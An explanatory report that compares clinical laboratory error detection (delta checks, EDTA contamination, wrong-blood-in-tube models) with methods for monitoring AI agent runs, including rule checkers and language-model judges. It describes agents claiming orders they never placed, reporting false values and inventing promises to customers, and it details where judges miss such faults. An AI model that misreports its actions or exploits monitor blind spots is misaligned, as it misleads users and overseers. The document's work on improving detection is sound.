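Each alert also takes time to investigate. In an interview with CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, Schifman said that the work ranges from looking up a recent transfusion to retrieving and retesting the old specimen. Staff found more problems in episodes with more alerts.

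If many patients in a row seem to have changed, a change in the analyser is the more likely explanation. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) bases a quality control method on this, tracking the share of recent patients whose results changed by more than the reference change value.

### Detectors that combine several quantities

A person reviewing an alert seldom relies on one number. If potassium, creatinine and red-cell size have all shifted, a sample mix-up is more likely than if only one has. Machine-learning models that detect wrong blood in tube use such combinations.

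Rosenbaum and Baron (2018) trained a model on pairs of samples in which the hospital had measured the same 11 quantities twice within 36 hours. They created artificial mix-ups by switching some of the later results between patients. The model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen mix-up a higher score than a randomly chosen correct pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers ran the model on live results, it flagged 217 samples. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024) report in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* that the researchers reviewed the records of 23 of these patients and could explain most of the flags by something about the patient, such as dialysis.

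Farrell (2021), in *Identifying mislabelled samples*, compared eight models with laboratory staff, again on artificial swaps. The best model classified 92.1 per cent of cases correctly and the simplest decision tree 86.5 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent for the staff. The staff were at a disadvantage because they had only deidentified results and could not check the patient's file for a dialysis session. Half the cases were swaps, a far higher proportion than in ordinary laboratory work.

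A test can have a high AUC and still have a very low positive predictive value (PPV). In *Highly accurate and explainable detection of specimen mix-up*, Mitani, Doi and colleagues (2020) used at least three earlier samples from each patient and reached an AUC of 0.998. According to Lorde and colleagues, conventional delta checks on the same data had an AUC of 0.938 but a PPV of only 0.4 per cent. The new model's PPV was 44 per cent.

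More recent work has mostly confirmed that this kind of detector works on artificial swaps. Sürmeli and colleagues tried every combination of nine blood-count quantities. MCV alone detected 74.5 per cent of swaps, and adding the variation in red-cell size raised this to 85 per cent. Performance levelled off at about six quantities, with an AUC of 0.98. The two red-cell measures contributed most, as expected from the index of individuality.

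Artificial swaps may be easier to find than real ones. Many researchers switch samples at random across a hospital, whereas a nurse is more likely to confuse two patients on the same ward, who may have similar illnesses. Sürmeli and colleagues therefore swapped only samples taken on the same ward on the same day. But they left out samples taken within 90 days after a transfusion, which are hard to judge because the patient still carries some of the donor's red cells. They also had to assume that the hospital's original data contained no mix-ups. If it did, the model learned from them as examples of correct pairs.

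*A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of "Wrong Blood …" Errors* (Farrell, Makuni and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence from routine work. For 22 weeks, the researchers ran a model on blood counts that had already passed a public hospital's usual checks. Each week they tested the five most suspicious samples for blood group and other inherited red-cell markers. Of the 110 samples, 12 contained the wrong patient's blood (a PPV of 10.9 per cent), all missed by the existing procedures.

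Nobody knows how many mix-ups the model missed among the 38,187 blood counts. If 1 in 2,000 were mixed up, there would have been about 19, and the model would have found 63 per cent of them. Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.17 undetected mix-ups per 1,000 samples. At that rate, there would have been about 121 at this hospital, and the model would have found about a tenth of them.

A 2026 review by Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, finds that many applications of AI in clinical chemistry still rely mainly on retrospective or internal tests. It also describes Graham and colleagues' study of mostly young patients, in which the estimated positive predictive value ranged from 1 to 75 per cent depending on the alarm threshold the researchers chose.

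### When one sample in 2,000 is wrong

Suppose a laboratory receives 100,000 blood samples, each with an earlier result for comparison. If 1 in 2,000 contains the wrong patient's blood, roughly the rate that blood-group comparisons suggest, then 50 samples are wrong and 99,950 are right. The table shows the results of three checks on these samples.

| Check | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
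|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, Barcelona limits | 83% | 10% | 42 | 9,995 | 0.4% |
| Blood-count model, sensitive setting | 80% | 1.7% | 40 | 1,700 | 2.3% |
| Blood-count model, strict setting | 50% | 0.34% | 25 | 340 | 6.8% |

The creatinine row is based on the Barcelona limits, which caught 10 of 12 mislabelled samples. Its PPV is close to the 0.3 per cent that Schifman's laboratories found in practice. The other rows use the best blood-count model from Sürmeli and colleagues, who report PPVs of 19 and 42 per cent for these settings at an assumed error rate of 1 in 200. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from those figures. When mix-ups are ten times rarer, staff using the same model at the sensitive setting have to investigate more than 40 samples for each one that is wrong.

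For half the alarms to be real at 80 per cent sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only 1 correct sample in 2,500. The alternative is to accept that most alarms are false and limit the number of samples followed up. Farrell's group followed up five a week, however many looked suspicious.

### What an agent's work can be compared with

For an agent run, four things can take the place of a patient's previous result: an earlier state of the same run, a fact stored outside the run, a clean run of the same task, and the usual path of successful runs.

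An earlier state of the run is the easiest reference to obtain, because the log already contains it. In the version of the council's run where the agent reads the right column first, it overwrites the correct figure at step 6, and spending for 2024 falls by 20 per cent between two versions of the notes. The year was already over, so the fall cannot reflect a real change in spending. In the original run, the agent writes down the wrong figure first, so there is no earlier one to compare it with. Blood banks have the same problem when the first sample on record is the wrong one.

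The idea behind the index of individuality also applies to agent runs. A past year's spending, a customer's number and a town's population should stay the same for a whole run, so any change in them needs an explanation. Drafts and plans change constantly, so comparing their versions would produce mostly false alarms. Even a change in a stable quantity may be a correction. When the council's agent switched from households to residents at step 10, the amount per head changed sharply because the earlier figure was wrong.

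A stored fact from outside the run can also make a wrong result look right. Suppose the council still has last year's report, which gives road spending for 2023 as €80 per resident. The new report also gives €80, because the agent read the 2023 column by mistake. A delta check would find no change and pass the result. An alert for identical figures would be more useful here than one for large changes.

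### What a clean run of the same task adds

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a known good run helps. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five multi-agent applications, such as one that writes database queries and one that drafts a book. The researchers ran each application on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, which gave 275 recorded runs (traces), 25 of them clean. The faults came from the agents' surroundings rather than their reasoning. A tool might fail, respond slowly or return altered data, a request might go to the wrong agent, or a guardrail might let through a request it should block.

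Five language models received one trace at a time and had to rank ten possible faults and a "no fault" option. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8 per cent of the faulty traces, compared with about 9 per cent for random guessing. It named both the fault and the affected component in 22 per cent. False alarms were less of a problem, as it recognised 22 of the 25 clean runs as fault-free.

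The averages hide large differences between faults. When a tool failed, DeepSeek's top three guesses included the fault in 24 of 25 cases, because the trace contained an error message. They included altered tool output in only 4 cases and a bypassed guardrail in only 1. These two faults are the closest to the errors this report covers, since the record of the run looks normal afterwards.

The researchers then gave some of the models a second trace, a clean run of the same input. For Qwen3-14B, the largest Qwen model in the test, the share of faults placed in the top three rose by 10.7 percentage points, from about 35 per cent. Most of the improvement was on faults that change something measurable. Recognition rose by 55 points for oversized responses and 35 points for slow tools. Some models also got better at noticing requests that went to the wrong place.

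The clean run did not help with the two quiet faults. Results for altered output fell by 5 to 15 points, and those for the bypassed guardrail stayed the same or fell slightly. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain that the guardrail also let the request through in the clean run, so the two records looked alike. If so, comparing them could not reveal the fault, and a checker would need the rule that the guardrail enforces. But elsewhere the paper describes these requests as ones the guardrail should have blocked, which is hard to reconcile with a clean run that let them through.

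When a tool's output was altered, however, the models had both the altered and the clean versions, and the researchers had confirmed by automatic comparison that the two differed. The models still failed to treat the difference as a sign of corruption. An ordinary program that compares the outputs line by line might do better, though it would have to ignore harmless differences. The researchers left such rule-based detectors to later work.

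Timing varied between runs even though the conditions were unusually favourable to comparison. All agents used the same model with its randomness turned off, and each pair of runs had identical inputs. A fault meant to delay a message between agents by 15 seconds produced measured differences from −3 to +26 seconds, because the receiving agent's own work took longer in some runs than in others.

### Straying from the usual path

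If no single clean run is available, a checker can use what successful runs have in common. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 7,003 runs by 22 models on 108 office and programming tasks, with three attempts per model and task. For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set C of tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. If T is the set of tools in a given run, its adherence to the path is

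A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

A run that uses three of four usual tools and one unusual one scores 3/5, or 0.6.

To separate luck from ability, Lee looked only at cases where the same model had both succeeded and failed at the same task. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average. This difference is statistically solid but small. It is less than the normal variation between runs, since scores had a standard deviation of 0.086 across three attempts even where the model succeeded every time.

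Lee also found that the gap between runs that would succeed and runs that would fail appeared late. It was not statistically significant at a tenth, a quarter or half of the way through, but it was at three-quarters, when it measured 0.015. Lee concludes that agents drift from the path gradually and that a single early mistake does not explain the failures.

However, the data do not rule out early mistakes, because the measure includes only tool names. The council's agent opened the accounts with the spreadsheet tool, as a successful agent would have, but read the wrong column, so its adherence could still be perfect. An early error of this kind would first show up in the measure when later steps began to go wrong and the agent used other tools, which is the pattern Lee found.

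Lee also reports that one unusual tool call makes the next one 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual, and takes this as evidence that drift reinforces itself. A simpler explanation for at least part of this effect is that agents often call the same tool several times in a row. After an error, they retried the failed tool in about 47 per cent of cases. Three calls in a row to an unusual tool may therefore reflect only one unusual decision.

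Lee estimates that if a monitor checked each run at the three-quarter mark and restarted the third with the lowest adherence, the success rate of those runs would rise by 8.8 percentage points, from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. Nobody has tried such a monitor. The estimate covers only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds, and it assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as a successful one.

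That assumption accounts for much of the predicted gain. In the 515 mixed cases, the average attempt succeeded 49.4 per cent of the time, so trying again would by itself produce about half of the gain. The figures also imply that the alarm is weak, since about 55 per cent of the flagged runs would have failed, compared with 51 per cent of all runs in the mixed cases. Restarting the other flagged runs would discard attempts that were going to succeed, after the agent had completed most of the work.

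### When the task is new

All these comparisons work best on tasks that someone has done before. Lee could define a usual path for only 74 of the 108 tasks, because the others had fewer than three successful runs. Those excluded tasks are presumably the hardest, where a check would be most useful. Comparing with a known clean run has a similar drawback, because anyone who has a clean run for exactly the same input usually has the answer too. This comparison is more useful to developers, who can rerun old tasks after changing a model or a tool and look for differences.

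A new task also lacks a limit for judging whether a difference is too large. The reference change value depends on measurements of how much healthy people's results fluctuate. Nobody has measured how much correct runs on the council's question differ in their tools, length or intermediate figures, so a checker that sees 25 steps in this run and 18 in another has no basis for deciding whether the difference matters.

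When a task has no earlier result, results from similar tasks can partly substitute for one, just as a laboratory uses the normal range for a patient it has never tested. For example, neighbouring towns' spending on roads would show whether €80 per resident is absurd, but it would help much less in determining whether the correct figure is €80 or €100.

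## Rules that relate the parts of one record

A result can contradict another part of its own record even without an earlier result for comparison. Conjugated bilirubin, for example, is one part of total bilirubin and so can't exceed it. If a report shows a higher value for conjugated than for total bilirubin, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. Because such rules don't require a previous run, they suit agents working on new tasks.

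### Potassium from the wrong tube

The tube for a blood count contains EDTA, usually added as a potassium salt, to prevent clotting by binding calcium. If a nurse fills that tube from a syringe and then fills the chemistry tube from the same syringe, some EDTA may get into the chemistry sample. The analyser then measures potassium that did not come from the patient. Very high potassium can stop the heart, so a doctor may start emergency treatment that the patient doesn't need.

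*Potassium ethylenediaminetetraacetic acid (kEDTA) sample cross-contamination* (Lorde, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) describes how kEDTA contamination changes a sample's test results. EDTA binds calcium, magnesium and zinc, so the usual colour tests for all three read too low. It also removes zinc from alkaline phosphatase, which makes this enzyme less active. High potassium with low values for the other four therefore suggests contamination.

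These signs appear at different EDTA concentrations. If the salt carries two potassium ions, each millimole of EDTA per litre raises potassium by 2 millimoles per litre and lowers measured calcium by at most 1. At 0.9 millimoles per litre, EDTA raises a normal potassium of 4.2 to an alarming 6.0 and could lower calcium from 2.4 to 1.5, which is plainly abnormal. But in one experiment that Lorde and colleagues cite, alkaline phosphatase did not change at 0.89 millimoles of EDTA per litre and fell by only 7 per cent at 1.86.

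At one hospital, 28 of 117 samples with a potassium of 6.0 or more contained a significant amount of EDTA. The table shows how well a low result for each of the other quantities identified these 28 samples.

| Low result | Contaminated samples flagged | Other samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc | 100% | 37% |
| Calcium | 80% | 8% |
| Magnesium | 80% | 5% |
| Alkaline phosphatase | 29% | 1% |

Requiring all four signs would catch at most 29 per cent of the contaminated samples. Accepting any one sign would catch all of them, but would also flag at least 37 per cent of the samples with genuinely high potassium. The positive predictive value also depends on the hospital's contamination rate. For low magnesium, it would be 83 per cent here, but 41 per cent at the 4.1 per cent contamination rate that another study found across five laboratories.

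Routine screening can do much worse than the table suggests. Sharratt, Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *EDTA sample contamination is common and often undetected*, found 31 contaminated samples, of which the laboratory's routine screening had caught nine. The other 22 were among samples with low calcium, magnesium or zinc, which are possible signs of EDTA contamination.

Measuring EDTA itself is more reliable, but only 1 of 26 laboratories in a 2014 British survey did so. At the hospital where Lorde and colleagues work, the analyser measures it automatically if potassium is at least 6.0, or if potassium is normal and calcium is 1.80 or lower. These triggers can still miss contamination. If a patient's true potassium is 2.9, which is too low, adding 0.4 millimoles of EDTA to the sample raises it to a normal 3.7 and lowers calcium from 2.4 to no less than 2.0. Neither trigger applies, so the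 laboratory reports a normal potassium for a patient who needs treatment.

### The condition of the sample

Laboratories can measure some faults in a blood sample directly. Haemolysis (the bursting of red cells) turns serum red, icterus (a high level of bilirubin) turns it yellow, and lipaemia (a high level of fat) makes it cloudy. According to *Handling of lipemic samples in the clinical laboratory*, modern analysers dilute a little of the sample, measure how much light it absorbs at several wavelengths, and calculate an index for each condition. The laboratory sets separate limits on these indices for each test. The potassium test needs a strict limit for haemolysis because red cells contain so much potassium.

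Judging colour by eye is less reliable. People often notice lipaemia only when triglycerides, the main blood fats, exceed 300 milligrams per decilitre. Colour can also suggest a condition the sample doesn't have. *Drug-induced plasma discolouration mimicking icterus risks inappropriate withholding of critical lactate* describes a drug that made a patient's plasma look icteric, which could have led staff to withhold an urgent result. In a survey of 1,405 European laboratories cited by Mrazek and colleagues, 30 per cent relied on visual inspection alone and 14 per cent did not regularly monitor the three conditions.

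*Cross-interference of hemolysis, icterus and lipemia* describes how one condition can distort the index for another, so a laboratory may reject a usable sample or accept an unusable one. The indices also don't detect EDTA, which is colourless.

An agent's log sometimes contains a similar signal, such as a notice that the harness cut a tool's output short or that a web page only partly loaded. A checker can use that notice without knowing the right answer.

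### Releasing results automatically

Many laboratories let a computer release results that pass a set of rules. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) advises sending a result to a person if it fails any rule. The patient's age and sex must be on file, and the analyser must not have reported a problem such as a clot. The three indices must be within their limits. The result must lie in an accepted range, must not be critical, and must pass a delta check if there is a recent earlier result.

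Laboratories can add consistency rules. For example, the ratio of albumin to total protein should lie between 0.25 and 1. Albumin is a protein, so a ratio above 1 is impossible and means that at least one of the values is wrong. The recommended limits for the ratio of two liver enzymes, AST and ALT, are 0.25 and 4. A ratio of 5 is unusual, but disease can cause it, so a result outside these limits is only a reason to check for an error.

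When a record must pass every rule, false alarms add up, as they do when a laboratory combines several delta checks. If six independent rules each hold back 3 per cent of correct results, together they hold back 17 per cent. Setting a range at the 5th and 95th percentiles of past results, one method that Rimac and colleagues accept, holds back about 10 per cent by itself.

Before using the rules, staff test whether the computer applies them as written by entering simulated results just below, at and above each limit. They then compare its decisions with those of a person and look closely at any result that the computer would release but the person would not. The recommendations include no figures for how many real errors such rules catch.

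### Rules for an agent's run

The same approach works on a trajectory. The table gives an example violation for each of five kinds of rule and shows what the rule would have done in the council's run. The first three examples come from runs or rules in *AgentRx*, and the other two are invented.

| Rule | Example of a violation | The council's run |
|---|---|---|
| Required actions come first | An agent cancels an order before the customer has confirmed | No alarm |
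| Amounts agree | An agent reports 11 available T-shirts, but the tool's list has a different number | Alarm at step 14: €4.16 million and €5.2 million |
| Identifiers appear in an earlier observation | An agent saves a file under one path and tries to open another that doesn't exist | No alarm |
| Every stored claim has a source | An agent notes that a shop is open on Sundays without having looked it up | No alarm |
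| The task matches the user's request | A manager agent asks its team to find jobs when the user wanted full-time jobs | Alarm at step 8: households instead of residents |

No rule flags step 3, where the error entered. The alarm at step 14 would still have been useful, because a program that compares two amounts would raise it despite the explanation that one of them probably includes bridges. The program would also raise it if that explanation were true, so someone would have to check.

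The different kinds of rule catch some of the same errors, but not all. In the earlier example of an agent that confirms the wrong $49.99 charge before a refund, the amounts agree and only the identifiers differ, so a rule that compares only amounts would miss the error.

A program must find two amounts before it can compare them. If the accounts list road repair as "highways", a program searching for the word "road" will miss it. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, measured this problem in tables from simulated cancer trials. Their program recalculated percentages, checked that no subgroup was larger than its group, and compared totals across tables. They planted 15 errors in each of ten reports. When the tables used the expected labels, the program found every error and raised no false alarms.

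After the researchers reworded some labels, the program found only 53 per cent of the errors. When a language model matched the labels and ordinary code still did the calculations, 149 of the 150 errors (99.3 per cent) were found. This approach is promising for agent logs, which vary even more in wording. But every planted error was of a kind the researchers had written a rule for, so the test could not measure how many errors of other kinds the program would miss.

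### Rules that a model writes for each run

Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so the diagnostic system AgentRx has a language model write them. It derives general rules from the tool descriptions and the operator's policy, if there is one. At each step it adds rules based on the task and the run so far.

Every rule has a guard, which determines whether the rule applies to a step, and an assertion, which must then be true. In the T-shirt example, the guard would be that the agent has fetched the product details and stated a number, and the assertion would be that this number equals the count in the tool's response. Code can check a rule like this. A language model checks rules that require reading, such as one about whether a customer agreed to a cancellation. A judge then receives the whole run with a list of violations and the evidence for each, and names the step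 from which the agent did not recover. The judge may disregard a violation.

In the published example of a check done by a language model, the instructions treat missing or ambiguous evidence as a pass. This limits false alarms, but a skipped confirmation is itself missing evidence, so a model that follows the instructions literally might pass a run that skipped one.

The researchers tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs. The table shows how often the judge named the same step as the human annotators.

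| Runs | Number | Judge alone | Judge with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
| Mixed, from two earlier collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Over all 170 runs, the violations helped the judge find about 11 more steps, an increase from 49 to 55 per cent. The paper also reports a 75 per cent improvement, but this is AgentRx's relative gain over an adapted version of the method from Zhang's group. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, adding the violations changed the score by between −1.7 and +4.0 percentage points, so the benefit depends on the model. The benefit was largest in the retail runs, perhaps because they came with a written policy from which to derive rules. Every run had failed, so the test does not measure the false-alarm rate.

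Violations can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if an agent had downloaded a PDF, which it had not. The violations the judge received concerned a content filter that blocked a request at step 51. The rule had correctly detected this symptom, but the judge treated it as the cause of the failure.

### Planted errors in a health record

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared handwritten rules with language-model judges on the same errors. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted, from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents look up results and place orders in a simulated health record. He then made 416 copies of these runs with one planted error each.

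Three checkers then examined the copies. The benchmark's grader compared answers and orders with a reference. The rule checker had no reference answers but could consult the full health record. It tested whether the agent acted on the right patient, fetched the required laboratory result before ordering, calculated the dose correctly, reported values that the record supported, and submitted the orders it claimed to have submitted. The third checker was a majority vote of six language models that saw the whole run.

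| Planted error | Copies | Grader | Rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| False value reported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order claimed but not placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
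| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The rules caught all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, which the grader had accepted because the final order was still correct. Together, the rules and the judges caught 97 per cent of all errors (95 per cent interval 95 to 98). They caught every error of seven of the eight kinds, so the dozen or so they missed must all be false values, about a fifth of the errors of that kind.

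The judges' accuracy depended on what they were given. With only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56 per cent of correct runs and could not tell them from faulty ones. Adding the agent's actions helped, and adding the record system's responses as well put another 39 percentage points between the share of faulty runs flagged and the share of correct runs flagged. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it reduced detection of false values by 18 points, perhaps because the reasoning sometimes repeated the false value. In 9 of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge noted that a value contradicted the record but still called the run safe.

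The 71 per cent figure for the rules probably overstates their performance, because the planted errors closely match what the rules test. Natural errors are a harder test. The checker flagged about 25 per cent of the 1,260 unaltered runs. It flagged only 9 of the 587 runs that the grader had accepted, so it must have flagged about 45 per cent of the 673 that the grader had rejected. Some of the other rejected runs may have failed for reasons that the rules were never meant to cover.

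False alarms are harder to assess because Ghafouri used the same checker to select the 193 correct runs, so it could not flag any of them. The nine accepted runs that it did flag are better evidence. In each, the agent correctly placed no order but had not looked up the result that would justify this. These were real faults, although they did not change the outcome. This suggests that false alarms were rare on these tasks.

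### Rules that act before an entry is saved

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used rules to stop errors during the run. Six agents had to summarise findings, prepare notes for cancer conferences and update follow-up plans in 48 cases with invented patients. For 43 of these cases, the researchers also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible false statement, such as a transfer letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

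Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three set-ups. In the first, the system checked only permissions and basic validity. The second added 11 rules that checked such things as whether a cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right patient and examination. The third also had a language model compare each proposed entry with the available documents. An agent could revise a blocked entry twice.

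The table shows the share of runs in which the agent saved a false or unsupported statement that could immediately affect the patient's care, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Set-up | Runs with a serious error | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7 to 26.2) | |
| Rules | 16.7% (11.0 to 22.3) | −2.8 (−6.1 to 0.5) |
| Rules and language-model checker | 13.2% (8.0 to 18.4) | −6.2 (−9.5 to −3.0) |

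The intervals for the three rates overlap because some cases were much harder than others. The estimates of the changes between rates are more precise because they compare the same cases under different set-ups. The rules alone may have had no effect, since the interval for their effect includes zero. Adding the language model reduced errors by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). These averages over the six agents were exploratory, and the effect was too small to establish for any single agent.

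In one run, an agent summarized a scan that showed a blood clot in a patient's lung. Nobody had yet told the treating doctors about the clot, but the summary also listed a finding from the previous day's X-ray, marked as already communicated. A reader might have concluded that the doctors knew about the clot. A rule blocked the X-ray entry because the report it cited belonged to a different examination.

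Most blocks were unnecessary. Only 36 per cent of the blocks in the second set-up and 32 per cent in the third stopped an entry that was wrong. Half of the unnecessary blocks in the second set-up came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a status that the researchers had not defined a check for. The agents still completed about as many tasks correctly, because they could revise their entries. In a hospital, some of these blocks would take up staff time.

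### What rules miss

Rules and language models together caught 97 per cent of errors in Ghafouri's study but prevented only about a third of serious errors in the radiology study. The two clinical studies involved different kinds of error. Ghafouri's planted errors mostly contradicted something in the health record or broke a written procedure, whereas in the radiology study the false statement was often already in the record. Agents in that study opened the misleading document in 83 per cent of the runs that contained one, and they cited it for 58 per cent of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in those runs. A statement that cites such a document has a genuine source about the right patient, so it can pass every rule about sources.

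Rules also miss errors that nobody anticipated. Ghafouri's checker caught none of the wrong codes. In *A case of severe pseudohyperkalaemia due to muscle contraction*, an infant tensed its arm and leg muscles while staff drew blood, which apparently raised the potassium in the sample by 3.2 millimoles per litre. The doctors suspected an error because the child had no symptoms, and they found the probable cause only after ruling out the common ones.

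Even a well-chosen rule can't detect false values that fit together. A checker could test the council's report with the equation

total spending = residents × spending per resident

Both the correct figures (€5.2 million = 52,000 × €100) and the wrong ones (€4.16 million = 52,000 × €80) satisfy the rule. The agent calculated the €80 from the €4.16 million, so the rule can catch only a mistake in the division. Similarly, when Mrs Okafor's blood carries Mr Jansen's label, her potassium, calcium and bilirubin results are consistent with one another because they come from one person.

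A consistency rule is most useful when the two values entered the record independently, as the figures in the accounts and the minutes did. Eminovic and colleagues recommend flagging any statement that conflicts with another source and requiring an agent to express uncertainty when its sources disagree. That would have caught the council's error at step 14, but only because the agent happened to open the minutes.

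## Language models as judges of a whole run

Rules catch only the errors that someone thought of in advance. A judge, a language model that reads a run and decides whether it went wrong, doesn't need the errors listed beforehand. Its prompt may contain only the user's request and the final reply, or every step as well. The prompt also tells it what to check, such as whether the reply looks satisfactory or whether each step followed a written procedure. The judge usually returns some reasoning and a verdict, and sometimes the faulty step, the type of fault and its confidence. In the council's run, only a judge that reads every step sees the figure from the minutes.

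A judge that flags most faulty runs may be good at detecting errors, or it may flag most runs regardless of whether they contain errors. To tell which, researchers need to know how often it flags error-free versions of the same runs.

### A support desk with planted faults

Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk for this purpose in *trajectory-judge*. To handle a refund request, an agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. It then refunds exactly the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies to the customer. The desk pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as real payment software would.

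Mohammadi used a fixed script that always follows the procedure as the agent, so its runs were correct by construction. Mohammadi then changed one step in copies of these runs and replayed the edited tool calls so that the desk's responses matched them. The test used 400 runs, of which 100 were clean and 50 had each of six types of fault. Of the 300 faults, 175 were outcome-preserving, so the customer still got the right refund or escalation.

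The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model. In one setup it read only the request and the reply, and was told not to treat the missing steps as evidence of a fault. In the other it read the whole run and had to check each step.

Four of the six faults left the reply exactly as it was in the clean run. The reply-only judge still flagged 34 to 76 per cent of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected any of them, because it was reading the same text as for a clean run. Mohammadi therefore compared each faulty run with its clean parent, the correct run it came from. If the judge flags only the faulty run in b₁₀ of n pairs, and only the parent in b₀₁ pairs, its *paired discrimination* is

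Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Δ is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean parents. It is 1 if a judge flags every faulty run and no parent, and 0 if the judge flags both equally often. Mohammadi could calculate Δ for the 251 faults whose parents were among the 100 clean runs.

| Planted fault | Outcome preserved | Reply-only judge flagged | Δ | Step-checking judge flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
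| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | Yes | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | Yes | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunded without an eligibility check | In half the runs | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stopped early | No | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
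| None (clean runs) | | 33% | | 0% | |

The reply-only judge's flag rates varied because it flagged some situations more often than others, even when the run was clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. A refund without an eligibility check can occur only where a refund is due, so this fault was concentrated in the kind of run that the judge often flagged even when clean.

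The flag rates changed when Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge flagged 20 to 26 per cent of the same four faults and 23 of the 100 clean runs, down from 33. Its paired discrimination on those faults was still zero.

Sorting faults by their effect on the outcome doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84 per cent of the faults that broke the outcome and 45 per cent of those that didn't. The first figure overstates how well it noticed serious faults, because more than half of those flags were on runs with an unchanged reply. The paired figures are 0.39 for faults that broke the outcome and 0.05 for those that didn't.

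### Faults that checking every step did not catch

The step-checking judge did worst on the invented promises, although it could read both the reply and everything the agent had done. One reply told the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but none of the steps mentioned a cancellation. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it.

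Mohammadi used only four invented sentences. The judge caught the one about an apology voucher in all 8 runs that contained it, but caught the other three only once in total across 42 runs. The 18 per cent detection rate therefore comes mostly from one sentence, and a different selection of sentences could have given a very different figure.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It caught 99 per cent of the faults, but its paired discrimination was −0.01. It still named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so the fault influenced which step it named but not whether it flagged the run. Mohammadi tried only one prompt, so the problem may lie in the prompt as much as in the model.

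Taking a majority vote of three answers from the larger model tripled the cost and brought no measurable improvement. A vote can't be expected to help with faults that the judge usually misses. If each answer flags a fault with probability p, independently of the others, the majority flags it with probability

3p² − 2p³

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. For p = 0.18, the judge's rate on invented promises, it is about 9 per cent. The actual vote caught 16 per cent, because the three answers tended to agree. Flagging a run if any of the three answers did so caught 36 per cent, with false alarms on 2 of the 100 clean runs instead of 1.

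### Is it the view or the instruction?

The two set-ups differed in what the judge read and in what it had to do. To separate these effects, Mohammadi tested all four combinations and published predictions before running the tests. This time the judge also assessed the clean parent run of every fault, for a total of 141 clean runs.

| The judge reads | The judge must | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
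|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

As expected, both reply-only judges failed on the faults that left the reply unchanged. When the judge was also shown the steps, it detected many of these faults, even when asked to judge only the reply. It detected every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy. The instruction to check each step made the most difference for these less obvious faults. Ghafouri's clinical judges also did better when they read the whole run, reaching a paired discrimination of 0.75.

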